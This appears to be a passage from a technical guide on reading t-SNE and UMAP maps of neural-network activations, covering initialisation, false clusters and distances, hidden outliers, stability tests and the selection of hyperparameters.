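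The scores are stronger evidence for using good starting positions than for trusting the layout. A correlation of 0.70 accounts for about half of the variation in distances, and the best result on the third dataset, 0.30, accounts for 9%. High agreement between coordinates is also partly due to the starting positions, which are nearly the same whether PCA is run on part of the data or all of it.

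Wang and colleagues also found that UMAP gave substantially worse results from random starts, even after the optimisation had converged, and that tuning the other settings didn't fix them. But they are less optimistic about informed starts, because t-SNE and UMAP did poorly from every start on a dataset that was already a two-dimensional curve. Even when the points began in exactly the right places, the forces could break the curve apart. An informed start evidently helps, but its success on the circle doesn't carry over to every shape.

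The size of the starting layout also matters. When Wang and colleagues started from the correct curve enlarged by a factor of 1,000, every method returned a perfect map, but only because the points were too far apart for the forces to move them. PCA coordinates of activations can have a spread in the tens or hundreds, so using them unscaled risks the same failure. The program openTSNE shrinks PCA coordinates to a standard deviation of 0.0001, and UMAP scales its spectral layout to a span of 20. A finished map that looks just like its starting layout may have failed in this way.

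### What separates the two methods

When both methods started from an informative initialisation, the most visible difference Kobak and Linderman found was that UMAP draws denser clusters with more white space between them. t-SNE can produce very similar maps if exaggeration, which multiplies the attractive forces by a constant factor, stays on. The wide gaps in a UMAP map therefore come partly from the method.

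Draganov, Jørgensen and colleagues (2023), in *ActUp*, trace this difference to normalisation. t-SNE divides each similarity by the sum over all pairs, so each is a share of a fixed total, while UMAP gives each link its own similarity between 0 and 1. The researchers put both algorithms into one program and switched the differences one at a time. Without normalisation, t-SNE separated clusters much as UMAP does. To make normalised UMAP run stably, they also had to replace its way of sampling forces and change its gradient steps, so calling normalisation "a single switch" is a slight simplification.

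The other differences had little effect on their scores, including the starting positions, subtracting the nearest neighbour's distance, the way of combining the two directions of a link, and the constants a and b. On a dataset of clothing images, the accuracy of guessing an image's class from its neighbours on the map had a standard deviation across these switches of 0.5 percentage points for UMAP and 0.7 for t-SNE. A score for how well clusters matched the classes varied more, by 4.1 points for t-SNE.

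This is compatible with the finding that the start is critical, because both scores depend on which points are together, not on where each cluster lies. Swapping two distant clusters on the map would change the distances that Kobak and Linderman measured but not the accuracy. Draganov and colleagues saw clusters change places when the start changed, although they judged the relevant relationships between clusters to be consistent. In *GiDR-DUN*, an earlier version of the work, Draganov, Nellemann and colleagues (2022) reported that they couldn't reproduce the claim that the start alone turns one method's maps into the other's. Kobak and Linderman's comparison doesn't depend on that claim, since it attributes the large-scale layout to the start and leaves open what causes the denser clusters.

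Researchers still disagree about which forces make UMAP's clusters compact. Böhm and colleagues describe UMAP as t-SNE with stronger attraction, which fits the effect of exaggeration. Draganov and colleagues prove that UMAP has less attraction relative to repulsion, but their theorem assumes a distance so large that the pair's similarity is below 1/(n² + 1). With 500 points, that is less than 1 in 250,000, so the theorem describes pairs that are hardly neighbours and doesn't settle what happens within a cluster. In their own experiment, doubling the attraction in t-SNE gave tighter clusters, which points towards Böhm's account.

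The study also leaves perplexity and n_neighbors out of its list of switches. It compares a = b = 1 with UMAP's fitted values, but this comparison doesn't cover the full range of min_dist. The finding that most settings hardly matter therefore applies to the differences between the two algorithms and doesn't extend to the settings users normally change.

### A starting configuration

For the 500 coffee cups, koalas and other photographs in Tiny VGG, a reasonable first setup is:

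| Choice | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | Scaled to length 1, Euclidean distance | Gives the same neighbours as cosine distance; leave the scaling out if response strength matters |
| Prior PCA | None | 500 points are few enough to use the full vectors |
| t-SNE start | First two principal components, standard deviation 0.0001 | Keeps some large-scale layout while leaving the forces strong enough to act |
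| Perplexity | 30, then 10 and 100 | 30 is a common default; the others show which groups depend on it |
| Early exaggeration | 12 for 250 steps, then none for 750 | Gathers related points first without leaving the final clusters artificially tight |
| UMAP start | Spectral | Random starts preserved the large-scale layout less well, even though they hardly changed scores based on neighbours and classes |
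| n_neighbors | 15, then 50 | 15 neighbours fit within a class of 50 photographs; 50 don't |
| min_dist | 0.1 | Keeps groups compact without piling up their points |

Making both a t-SNE and a UMAP map is worthwhile because neither method has been proven to produce better layouts. Groups that appear in only one map need a closer look. Agreement between the maps is weaker evidence that a group is real, since both methods start from the same distances and mainly preserve local neighbourhoods. Bergam and colleagues prove that even a carefully configured t-SNE map can't show how strongly its clusters are separated in the data.

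With tens of thousands of vectors, reducing the data to 50 components with PCA saves a good deal of time, provided the vectors keep mostly the same nearest neighbours. A perplexity of 30 also covers a much smaller share of a dataset this large. The openTSNE guide, as of June 2026, suggests optimising first at a perplexity of 500 and then at 50 for another 250 steps, so that the broad layout forms before the fine groups separate.

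## Recognising false clusters, distances and outliers in maps

A t-SNE map can't show how strongly its clusters are separated. Bergam and colleagues prove this by constructing strongly clustered and weakly clustered datasets that have exactly the same maps. Their proof relies on the fact that adding the same constant to every squared distance between points leaves the map unchanged.

### The same map from strong and weak clusters

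The silhouette score measures how well a dataset separates into given groups. For a point i, let a be its average distance to the other points in its group, and let b be its average distance to the points in the nearest other group. Then

s(i) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The dataset's score is the average over all its points. It is near 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, near 0 if points are about as far from their own group as from the nearest other group, and negative if they are closer to another group than to their own.

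Suppose that any two photographs of the same class lie at a distance of 1 in activation space, and any two photographs of different classes at a distance of 3. Adding 100 to every squared distance has this effect:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a class | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between classes | 9 | 109 |
| Distance within a class | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance between classes | 3 | 10.44 |
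| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Probability of picking a given photograph of the same class, relative to one of another class (σ = 1) | 54.6 | 54.6 |

The last row stays the same because, for any constant C,

exp(−(d² + C)/2σᵢ²) = exp(−C/2σᵢ²) · exp(−d²/2σᵢ²)

The factor exp(−C/2σᵢ²) is the same for all of point i's neighbours, so it multiplies the numerator of p(j|i) and every term of the denominator, and cancels. A given σᵢ also produces the same perplexity as before, so the program sets σᵢ to the same value. All the probabilities are therefore unchanged, and a run from the same starting layout gives the same map.

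Such datasets are easy to construct by giving each photograph its own extra axis and moving it √50 ≈ 7.07 along that axis. Any two photographs then differ by √50 on each of two extra axes, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance.

Larger constants push the silhouette score arbitrarily close to 0. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered dataset and any chosen fraction, there is an "impostor" dataset with that fraction of the original's silhouette score and the same t-SNE maps at every perplexity. Even a map with a perfect score of 1, where each group has shrunk to a single point, can come from data with any score between 0 and 1. They prove similar results for two other measures of cluster separation.

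In one demonstration, researchers made an impostor of a real dataset of 2,638 cells, each described by 50 numbers. They shrank all the squared distances between cells, added 1 to each, and computed a new set of points with the resulting squared distances. The t-SNE maps of the real dataset and the impostor were almost impossible to tell apart, but the matrix of all pairwise distances showed much weaker clusters in the impostor.

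The impostor dataset needs far more than 50 dimensions, since at most 51 points can be equally far from one another in 50 dimensions. Reducing the data with PCA first should therefore limit the problem. In a test on 1,000 points from two clusters in 100 dimensions, datasets with very different silhouette scores no longer produced exactly the same map after PCA, but their maps were still similar.

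The impostor's clusters are real, but the map misrepresents how strong they are. The impostor keeps the order of all the distances, so every cell has the same nearest neighbours, and guessing a cell's type from them would be just as accurate. As Bergam and colleagues acknowledge, it can even be useful that t-SNE ignores a constant added to every squared distance, because noise spread over many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to each one. Independent noise with a variance of 0.01 in each of 5,000 dimensions adds 100 on average, with a standard deviation of only 2. The difference of 8 between the squared distances in the table would still be visible on a t-SNE map, although the silhouette score would be close to 0.

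### Different maps from nearly the same data

Adding a larger constant also makes all distances nearly equal. If the constant is 10,000 instead of 100, the squared distances in the example become 10,001 and 10,009, which differ by 0.08%. Suppose a second dataset has the same photographs grouped by background instead of class, with the same constant added. The squared distance between any two photographs then differs by at most 0.08% between the datasets, yet one map groups the photographs by class and the other by background.

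Bergam and colleagues prove that every map t-SNE can produce also comes from some dataset whose points are all nearly the same distance apart. In their experiment, changing the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by about 1% produced very different maps. Points in high-dimensional data are often nearly equidistant, so a histogram of the pairwise distances is a useful check before interpreting a map. If most distances are within a few per cent of one another, a minor change in preprocessing could rearrange the map.

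t-SNE can also lose real clusters when a single point is added. It clearly separated 400 points drawn from two bell-shaped clusters in 2,000 dimensions, but adding one point at the average of all the others destroyed the two groups on the map. In high dimensions, an average is usually much closer to the points than they are to each other. If the clusters have a variance of 1 in each dimension, the squared distance between two points in the same cluster is about 4,000, but the squared distance from each point to the cluster's centre is only about 2,000. If the two centres are not too far apart, the added point becomes the nearest neighbour of most points and pulls them all towards it. The effect persisted with 5,000 points, and it gets stronger as perplexity falls. On a real dataset of 2,225 news articles about five topics, adding 220 points designed to link the topics could halve the map's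 silhouette score.

This can happen unintentionally, for example when someone adds a layer's average activation vector to a map as a landmark. One way to find such points is to count how many neighbour lists each point appears in. If one vector is among the nearest neighbours of most of the 500 photographs, the map should be redrawn without it.

UMAP was similarly unstable for nearly equal distances in the same tests. Its map of the single-cell impostor looked much like the original's, but with some clusters in different places. A likely reason is that UMAP computes its neighbour graph from plain distances rather than squared ones, so adding a constant to the squared distances changes the link weights slightly. For a point with neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 3, adding 100 to the squared distances changes the weights from 1, 0.41 and 0.17 to 1, 0.46 and 0.13. Adding one point at the average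 affected UMAP less than t-SNE, but adding several could still change the shapes of its clusters considerably.

### Outliers that move into the crowd

Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the empty strip between it and all the other points by the largest distance between any two of those other points, or by 1 if that distance is below 1. They prove that for large datasets this number can't exceed about 3.3 on any finished t-SNE map, however extreme the outlier is in the data.

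The limit exists because each point's pᵢⱼ values add up to at least 1/(2n), which is 0.001 for 500 photographs. Suppose 499 photographs fill a region 10 units across on the map and the last one lies 100 units away. Its map similarities qᵢⱼ add up to at most about 0.00002, so attraction far outweighs repulsion and the optimisation pulls the photograph towards the others.

In practice, t-SNE seldom showed outliers with a value above 0.2, and it placed some of them among the other points. One test used 5,050 financial transactions, including 50 fraudulent ones that were all outliers in the data. PCA kept most of the fraudulent transactions apart on the map, but t-SNE mixed them with the legitimate ones. UMAP also hid outliers and tended to place them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE often left them at the edge.

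The abnormally long patch vectors found in some ViTs could disappear in the same way. A histogram of vector lengths would show them more reliably than a map.

### When real clusters do appear

Earlier theorems had shown that t-SNE separates sufficiently distinct clusters. In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved that during the early exaggeration phase, a cluster's points contract exponentially fast into a small ball if their neighbour probabilities are high enough within the cluster and close to zero for points in other clusters. Two balls could still end up in the same place, though a random start makes this very unlikely.

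Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that the clusters also stay apart. With high probability, any two points in the same cluster end up at most half as far from each other as either is from any point in another cluster. This requires nearly equal distances within each cluster, larger distances between clusters, and no cluster much smaller than the average.

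These conditions allow clusters that overlap heavily by ordinary standards. Take bell-shaped clusters with a variance of 1 in each of d dimensions. The squared distance between two points in the same cluster averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). If the centres of two clusters are Δ apart, the average squared distance between points in different clusters is larger by Δ². This difference starts to stand out from the random variation when Δ² is of order √d, so Δ must be of order d^¼, ignoring logarithmic factors. In 10,000 dimensions that is about 10, although each cluster has a radius of about 100. A random projection onto a plane would show the clusters apart only if Δ were of order 100.

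The guarantees don't conflict with the impostors, because they show that clusters in the data produce clusters on the map, not the reverse. They also cover the weak clusters in the table. Linderman and Steinerberger state their conditions in terms of the probabilities, which the added constant doesn't change. Arora and colleagues' conditions also hold after the shift, because all distances within a class are still equal and those between classes are still larger. Both theorems therefore predict clear clusters for data with a silhouette score of 0.04.

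It is less clear how far these results apply to ordinary t-SNE runs. Linderman and Steinerberger consider the common exaggeration factor of 12 and step size of 200 acceptable for up to about 20,000 points. But their condition also limits the product of the two to about 0.9n. For 500 photographs the limit is 450, and the common settings give 2,400. The theorem of Arora and colleagues requires an exaggeration factor that grows with the number of points.

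Both theorems also describe the layout at the end of early exaggeration, when most programs still have hundreds of steps to run. In numerical examples in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) found that the layout changes significantly after this phase. They also proved that for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, with the same fixed σ for all, the layout with the lowest KL divergence puts nearly all the points in one tiny region. A real run may never reach that layout. Their examples mainly suggest that t-SNE separates two groups correctly but places many points within each group next to the wrong neighbours.

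### The dispute over single-cell maps

Biologists have disagreed about whether these maps are useful at all. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) argues that they are not useful for exploring gene activity in single cells. One of its tests compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest neighbours on the map. The average Jaccard distance between the two lists, which is the fraction of all the listed cells that appear in only one list, was consistently above 0.7. At a distance of 0.7, the lists share only about 14 of their 30 neighbours.

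Another test compared two methods for merging datasets from different laboratories. Both methods mixed the cells about equally well in the full data, but on UMAP maps one seemed to have mixed them well and the other hardly at all.

Chari and Pachter trained a neural network, Picasso, to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant while preserving some of the distances between them. In their tests, the elephant preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, or better, so they called the shapes on such maps arbitrary.

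Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but objected that both measure only distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. They added scores based on each cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map. Guessing a cell's type from these neighbours was over 90% accurate for t-SNE and UMAP and under 62% accurate for PCA and the elephant. t-SNE and UMAP kept between 15% and 40% of a cell's true nearest neighbours as neighbours on the map, while the other two kept under 5%. Most of a cell's neighbours on a t-SNE or UMAP map are therefore of the same type as the cell but aren't among its true nearest neighbours.

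This reply refutes the elephant argument, because a map that mixes up cell types isn't equivalent to one that separates them. But the reply doesn't show that clusters on a map are real. The type labels came from earlier clustering of the same data, which could favour methods that draw clusters. Lause and colleagues checked for this bias with simulated cells of known types, and t-SNE and UMAP again separated the types while PCA and the elephant did not. However, the simulated data contained real clusters, so the test couldn't measure how often a map shows clusters that don't exist.

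They also found much higher silhouette scores on t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the full data, and suggest that high-dimensional distances may not be worth preserving. Bergam and colleagues would call this exaggeration. Both descriptions can be right, because a map can make real types easier to see while overstating how distinct they are.

The practical disagreement is fairly narrow. Both sides reject measurements taken from the map and want any finding tested in the original data. Lause and colleagues recommend maps for forming hypotheses, whereas Chari and Pachter worry that people will adjust the settings until they see what they expected. They also point out that commonly used software uses the same neighbour graph for clustering and for UMAP, so agreement between the map and the clusters is not independent confirmation of the clusters. All this evidence comes from cell data, and the percentages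 may differ for a network's activations.

### Which readings need a check

The checks below should use the same vectors and distance measure as the map:

| Reading | Can one rely on the map? | Check in activation space |
|---|---|---|
| Most photographs in this region belong to one class | Usually, if the class labels don't come from the activations | Count how many of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours share its class |
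| These two photographs are very similar | No | List their nearest neighbours |
| The wide gap means that two classes are very distinct | No | Compute the silhouette score |
| Koalas are closer to teddy bears than to cars | No | Compare the average distances between the classes |
| A large island means a varied class | No | Compare the average distances within the classes |
| There are no outliers | No | Plot vector lengths and each point's distance to its tenth neighbour |
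| The classes overlap, so the layer can't distinguish them | No | Train a linear classifier and test it on new photographs |
| One class consists of two subgroups | Not without a test | Project new photographs onto the line between the subgroups |

Maps of real data can show false subgroups. In *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2023), a t-SNE map of 864 cells at a perplexity of 40 suggested that one group might be two. The split didn't appear at a perplexity of 120, and hierarchical clustering of the high-dimensional data didn't support it.

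For a class that appears as two islands, a more direct test is:

1. Make the map from half of the photographs and mark the two islands.
2. Compute the average activation vector of each island and the direction from one average to the other.
3. Take the photographs of the same class from the other half, and project their activation vectors onto this direction.
4. Plot the results as a histogram.

Two humps with a dip between them are evidence of two subgroups, while a single hump suggests that t-SNE has split one continuous group. The photographs in step 3 must be new, because the direction would clearly separate the original islands even if the activations were pure noise, given only 25 photographs and 1,690 activations. So few photographs also make the direction imprecise, so a few hundred per class would be better.

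Two subgroups can pass this test and still have a silhouette score near 0, as the weak clusters in the earlier table would. Such subgroups are real, but the difference between them is small compared with the other differences among the photographs, and the wide gap on the map exaggerates it.

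## Testing whether a map is stable

Checking a pattern in activation space takes some work, which may not be worthwhile if the pattern disappears when someone redraws the map. Redrawing the map is an easy first test, although patterns that aren't in the activations can also pass it.

### A procedure for 500 photographs

For the 500 photographs in Tiny VGG, a full test could go like this:

1. Make a reference map with settings chosen in advance.
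2. Make 20 more maps with different seeds and everything else unchanged.
3. Change one setting at a time, such as perplexity from 30 to 20 and then to 45, reusing the seeds and starting layouts from step 2.
4. Map 20 random subsets of 400 photographs each.
5. Map all 500 photographs 20 times more, each time adding a little fresh noise to the activations.
6. Align every map with the reference, using the photographs that appear on both, and measure how much the two differ.
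7. Compare the differences from steps 3 to 5 with those from step 2, which show how much maps differ by chance.

*LambdaLens* (2026), which examines one setting of a related projection method, pairs the starting layouts as in step 3. Without this pairing, a map made at a perplexity of 45 could differ from the reference because of its perplexity or its starting layout. The program should also stay the same, because *MEDAL* (2026) traces differences between t-SNE results at the same perplexity to internal details of the programs, such as how they build the neighbour graph.

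UMAP programs usually run on several processor threads at once, and *ScaleMAP* (2026) warns that the same seed then doesn't guarantee identical maps. In t-SNE, changing the seed has little effect if the run starts from PCA coordinates, so 20 nearly identical maps may only show that all 20 had the same start. Running t-SNE from a few random starts shows how much the layout depends on the starting positions.

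Step 4 needs a smaller perplexity because it maps only part of the data. Lin and Fukuyama cite a finding by Skrodzki and colleagues that mapping a share ρ of the data at perplexity P gives much the same impression as mapping all of it at P/ρ. With 400 of 500 photographs, ρ is 0.8, so a perplexity of 24 corresponds to 30 on the full set.

For t-SNE there is also a way to estimate the effect of small input changes without making new maps, which Zabel, Hennig and Nieselt (2026), in *Visualizing stability*, derive from the implicit function theorem. On a finished map, the forces g on the points are zero. If the data X change slightly, the map Y has to move so that they stay zero:

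dY = −(∂g/∂Y)⁻¹ (∂g/∂X) dX

This also shows which input features move which points. But it describes only small movements around one finished map, so it can't show whether another seed would change the layout.

### Two measures of change

Rotating or flipping a t-SNE or UMAP map doesn't change its meaning, so a comparison should ignore such differences. Procrustes distance does this. First centre both maps on zero and rescale each so that its squared coordinates add up to 1. If A and B are the resulting tables, with one row per photograph and two columns, then

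D = min over s and R of ‖A − sBR‖² = 1 − (σ₁ + σ₂)²

Here R is any rotation or reflection, s is a scale factor, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the singular values of the 2 × 2 matrix AᵀB. D is 0 for maps that match exactly and close to 1 for large maps that have nothing in common. Some programs report the square root of D or rescale differently, so only values from the same program are comparable.

Suppose four tight, equally large clusters sit at the corners of a square, and two adjacent clusters swap places in the next run. D is 0.75, although every photograph still has the same neighbours. If two diagonally opposite clusters swap places instead, D is close to 0, because a reflection undoes the swap. Procrustes distance therefore measures the layout as a whole, including the positions of clusters, which t-SNE and UMAP often place arbitrarily.

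Neighbour overlap measures the local arrangement. It is the average share of a point's k nearest neighbours on one map that are also among its k nearest neighbours on the other. Take five points on a line, with k = 2, and move only point c:

| Point | Position, map A | Position, map B | Neighbours, map A | Neighbours, map B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | b, c | b, c | 2 |
| b | 1 | 1 | a, c | a, c | 2 |
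| c | 3 | 5 | a, b | d, e | 0 |
| d | 7 | 7 | c, e | c, e | 2 |
| e | 8 | 8 | c, d | c, d | 2 |

The maps share 8 of 10 neighbours, an overlap of 0.8. Two unrelated maps would share a fraction k/(n − 1) of neighbours on average, which is 0.5 for five points but 0.02 for 500 photographs and k = 10. The average also doesn't show that c has lost both its neighbours and moved from one group to the other. Listing the photographs with the lowest overlap is useful because a claim about an outlier or a borderline case may depend on them.

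Even when runs overlap highly and the maps look much the same, later steps such as clustering the points on the map can give different results. *ibUMAP* (2026) presents a version of UMAP whose runs agreed with one another better than those of the standard umap-learn program on 58 of 66 datasets. Agreement was measured by the overlap of each point's 15 nearest neighbours. The paper warns that this kind of agreement doesn't mean that the map is faithful to the data or that its clusters are repeatable.

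### Maps that repeat perfectly and are still wrong

The largest set of repeated maps comes from Nylund and colleagues' *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026). They ran UMAP at its default settings (n_neighbors of 15 and min_dist of 0.1) on 31 datasets of between 100 and 11 million points. They ran it 1,000 times on most datasets and 10 times on the two largest, then measured the Procrustes distance from each map to the first map of the same dataset.

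Stability varied widely between datasets. For 200 points arranged in two circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters and outliers changed from run to run. People who each made one map with the same settings could therefore disagree about how many clusters the data contain.

Stable maps that show false structure are more worrying. A 3D Gaussian, a single bell-shaped cloud with no clusters, gave highly stable maps with patches of high and low density that its distribution doesn't have. (The paper's list of datasets describes the cloud as two-dimensional.) An analyst who knows that UMAP is random and repeats the map to check it would probably conclude that the patches are real.

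A likely reason is that a finite sample from a smooth distribution always has accidental clumps. UMAP builds these into its neighbour graph, and each run lays out practically the same graph from practically the same starting positions, so changing the seed produces much the same map. Testing whether a clump is accidental therefore requires changing the data.

### Median maps and added noise

Nylund and colleagues first combine the runs into a median map by aligning all the maps with a reference and taking each point's median position. If seven of ten runs put a photograph on an island at x = 0 and three put it on another at x = 10, its average position is x = 3, in the empty space between the islands, but its median position is x = 0. For the two circles, the median map showed the real clusters without anyone having to pick a favourable run.

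The paper says that every median position comes from at least one of the runs. If the median is taken separately for each coordinate, this is true of each coordinate but not of every point. For example, if three runs place a photograph at (0, 0), (1, 3) and (2, 1), its median position is (1, 1), where no run put it. A median map also hides the three runs that put a photograph on the other island. Nylund and colleagues therefore colour the points by how much they move, or draw an ellipse around each one to show its spread. Another option is to print several single maps, evenly spaced from the closest to the reference to the farthest, which shows the range of layouts without cherry-picking. Nobody has yet tested which of these displays readers interpret best.

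A median can't correct the Gaussian map, because all the runs produce similar maps. For such cases, Nylund and colleagues added normally distributed noise to the data before each run, testing seven levels from 0.1% to 100%. On average, 1% and 5% noise reduced overfitting with little effect on the quality scores. More noise made the maps worse at preserving local neighbourhoods but improved several scores for clusters and overall layout.

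The evidence for reduced overfitting is mainly an example picture of the Gaussian, and the quality scores are average ranks, which don't show how large the differences are. Subsampling had similar effects to heavy noise, but relative neighbourhood size could also explain them. If n_neighbors stayed at 15 when the data was cut to a tenth, each point's neighbourhood covered ten times as large a share of the dataset, which alone would shift the map towards the overall layout.

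A noise level also doesn't carry over from one dataset to another. If the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation 5% as large as that coordinate's own, the squared distance between two typical points changes at random by about 10%/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. That is 5.8% in three dimensions and 0.24% in the 1,690 dimensions of Tiny VGG's last pooling layer. For activations, it makes more sense to raise the noise until it changes, say, one in ten of the nearest neighbours in the full data, and to report that figure. If most points are almost equally far apart, as in the examples by Bergam and colleagues, very little noise is needed.

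### Comparing the map with structureless data

Another way to catch a stable but false pattern is to map data that have the same size and covariance as the activations but no clusters:

1. Run PCA on the activations and keep all the components, at most 499 for 500 photographs.
2. For each component, draw 500 random numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and that component's variance.
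3. Turn these numbers back into activation vectors, by multiplying them by the component directions and adding the average vector.
4. Make a map with exactly the same procedure as for the photographs, including any rescaling.
5. Do this for 20 artificial datasets, and compute the same number for every map, such as the silhouette score of the islands that a clustering algorithm finds.

If the gaps between islands are as wide on the artificial maps as on the real map, the gaps on the real map are not evidence of clusters. If the data had no structure, the real map would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of scoring higher than all 20 artificial maps.

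The artificial data keep the broad, linear features of the real data. Two real clusters along one axis become a single elongated cloud, so the comparison tests for the gap between the clusters and ignores the elongation. But activations after a ReLU are never negative and often very uneven, unlike values drawn from a normal distribution. A high score can therefore come from that difference instead of from clusters, and a dip in the histogram of new photographs is still better evidence for two subgroups.

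### Is t-SNE less stable than UMAP?

Many people think so, partly because of comparisons such as Becht and colleagues', in which t-SNE started at random and UMAP didn't. Atzberger, Cech and colleagues (2024) tested this belief on maps of texts in *A Large-Scale Sensitivity Analysis on Latent Embeddings and Dimensionality Reductions*. They turned three collections of documents into vectors in six ways and made 38,941 maps with four projection methods. They compared pairs of maps that differed in one respect, using neighbourhood measures with k = 7, correlations between distances, and a measure of how well the document categories separate.

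When one setting moved to the next value on its list, t-SNE maps changed least on all three kinds of measure. UMAP's neighbourhoods were quite sensitive to this change, but its overall layout was much steadier. When only the seed changed, t-SNE preserved neighbourhoods best by far, and UMAP preserved overall layout slightly better.

The comparison of settings somewhat favours t-SNE. Its perplexity rose from 5 to 55 in steps of 10, so only the first step more than doubled it, while UMAP's n_neighbors at least doubled at every step (2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200). Some of the other t-SNE comparisons only added iterations after the map had practically stopped changing. The results refute the idea that t-SNE is unusually unstable, but they don't show that it would be more stable than UMAP if both settings changed by the same factor.

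The seed comparison doesn't have this problem. However, the study used scikit-learn 1.2.1, whose t-SNE starts from PCA coordinates by default. If Atzberger and colleagues kept that default, some of the stability across seeds comes from those starting coordinates.

A smaller study of cell measurements, *Comparative analysis of dimension reduction methods for cytometry by time-of-flight data*, found a similar result. It ran each method on 100 bootstrap samples (random draws with replacement from the same cells), and t-SNE was one of the two most stable methods. However, the study compared only the overall distribution of distances on the maps, so a map would have scored perfectly even if all the cells had traded places.

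For changes in the data, Atzberger and colleagues don't reward a map for staying the same. They randomly altered the word counts and asked whether the map changed as much as the data did:

score = 1 − |similarity of the two datasets − similarity of their two maps|

If the data keep a similarity of 0.9 and the maps keep only 0.6, the score is 0.7. A map that doesn't change at all scores 0.9 rather than 1, because it has missed a real change in the data. Maps based on LDA, a method that summarises documents by topic, did poorly here, probably because LDA found nearly the same topics before and after the alteration. Preprocessing can make a map look stable by removing the alteration before it reaches the projection method.

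### Repeated maps of language model activations

The evidence so far comes from texts, cells and standard test data. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) examined how stable UMAP is on activations from two language models, GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B. (They name the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large but count 12 blocks, which fits the smallest GPT-2.) They ran passages from old books through the models and recorded the vector that each attention layer and each feed-forward layer in the middle blocks adds to the residual stream for each token. They left out the first token of each passage, whose vectors are abnormally long.

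They made a map by fitting UMAP with cosine distance to 100,000 random vectors and then placing 500,000 others on it. In both models, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs occupied different regions.

This separation appeared in every run, and the GPT-2 maps as a whole also looked very stable by eye. Ning and colleagues don't explain why. The separation also appears on their PCA maps, which don't depend on a random seed, so it is probably large enough in the data to show up despite UMAP's randomness. However, the PCA maps show averages over many passages, so they are weaker evidence about individual vectors.

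LLaMa's maps showed the same separation, but some had a few points very far from the rest, which squeezed the other points into a small area. Three of the six maps that Ning and colleagues show have this problem, one of them severely. Vector length couldn't be the cause, since cosine distance ignores it. No vectors had nearly zero length, which might have made their directions meaningless. The shortest had a length of 0.87, and the median was 5.73.

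They then looked for the outliers of one map in 15 of the 64 passages and found some in two. One passage had a single outlier out of 90,068 vectors, from the full stop after "Russian Pancakes" in a cookery text. The other had 137, all from the attention layer of block 19 and all at characters used to draw tables. Outliers from the two passages almost overlapped on the map, although their cosine similarity was only about 0.08.

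Fitting UMAP to 500,000 vectors instead of 100,000 made the problem worse, nearly always producing extreme outliers. A full day of adjusting settings didn't get rid of them either. Ning and colleagues suggest that a few rare vectors among the 5.8 million might trigger the outliers, but doubt this explanation if there are hundreds of such vectors. With 40, half of all samples of 100,000 would contain none of them, compared with about 3% of samples of 500,000, which fits their results. But if all 137 outliers from the one passage could trigger the problem, only 9% of the smaller samples would contain none, which supports their doubt.

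Outliers like these can also spoil a stability test. Suppose 499 photographs have an average squared distance of 1 from the centre of a map and one photograph lies 100 away. That photograph then accounts for about 95% of the map's total squared distance from the centre, so Procrustes distance mostly measures where that photograph lands in each map. Neighbour overlap is barely affected. It is therefore safer to align the maps without the outliers and to report how many there were.

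### Choosing settings by a quality score

Maps change with their settings, so one option is to let a program choose the settings. *Efficient and Robust Bayesian Selection of Hyperparameters in Dimension Reduction for Visualization* (Liao, Luo and Ma, 2023) describes a program that does this by optimising a quality score. It tries five random settings, fits a model that predicts the score, and uses the model to choose 15 to 20 more. Because scores also vary with the starting layout, the program averages ten runs at each of these later settings.

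Averaging makes the choice of perplexity more repeatable but doesn't determine which score to use. On 60 points in two groups, the best perplexity was about 9 under a score based on neighbour ranks and 45 under one based on the ratio of distances. On 360 photographs of objects, the best perplexities under two scores were about 43 and 324. Lause and colleagues found the same dependence on the score in the dispute over single-cell maps.

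A deeper problem is that most scores compare the map with the data, noise included. One common score is trustworthiness, which penalises a point's false neighbours on the map by how far down its true list they are:

T = 1 − 2/[nk(2n − 3k − 1)] · Σ (r − k)

The sum covers every false neighbour, and r is that neighbour's rank in the data. If map A in the five-point example were the data, c would have two false neighbours, d with rank 3 and e with rank 4. The sum would be 1 + 2 = 3, and T would be 1 − (2/30) · 3 = 0.8. When noise has determined which points are neighbours in the data, a map scores higher for reproducing that noise.

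Lin and Fukuyama measured the effect with two interlocked rings of 250 points each. They added noise to the rings' three dimensions, added seven more dimensions of pure noise, and made 40 t-SNE maps at each perplexity. Trustworthiness was highest at a perplexity of 40 when they compared the maps with the noisy data, but at 80 when they compared them with the clean rings. Only the map made at 80 separated the rings.

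For real data, where nobody has a clean version, they use the first r principal components as an estimate of the signal. They make several maps of the full data at each perplexity, score every map against those components, and pick the best. Scoring against the signal led to a higher perplexity in all ten of their comparisons:

| Data | Components treated as signal | Best perplexity, full data | Best perplexity, signal |
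|---|---|---|---|
| 864 cells | 5 | 40 | 120 |
| 864 cells | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| 5,000 cells | 5 | 50 | 110 |
| 5,000 cells | 8 | 45 | 65 |
| 280 gut microbiome samples | 5 | 50 | 90 |
| 280 gut microbiome samples | 8 | 60 | 85 |

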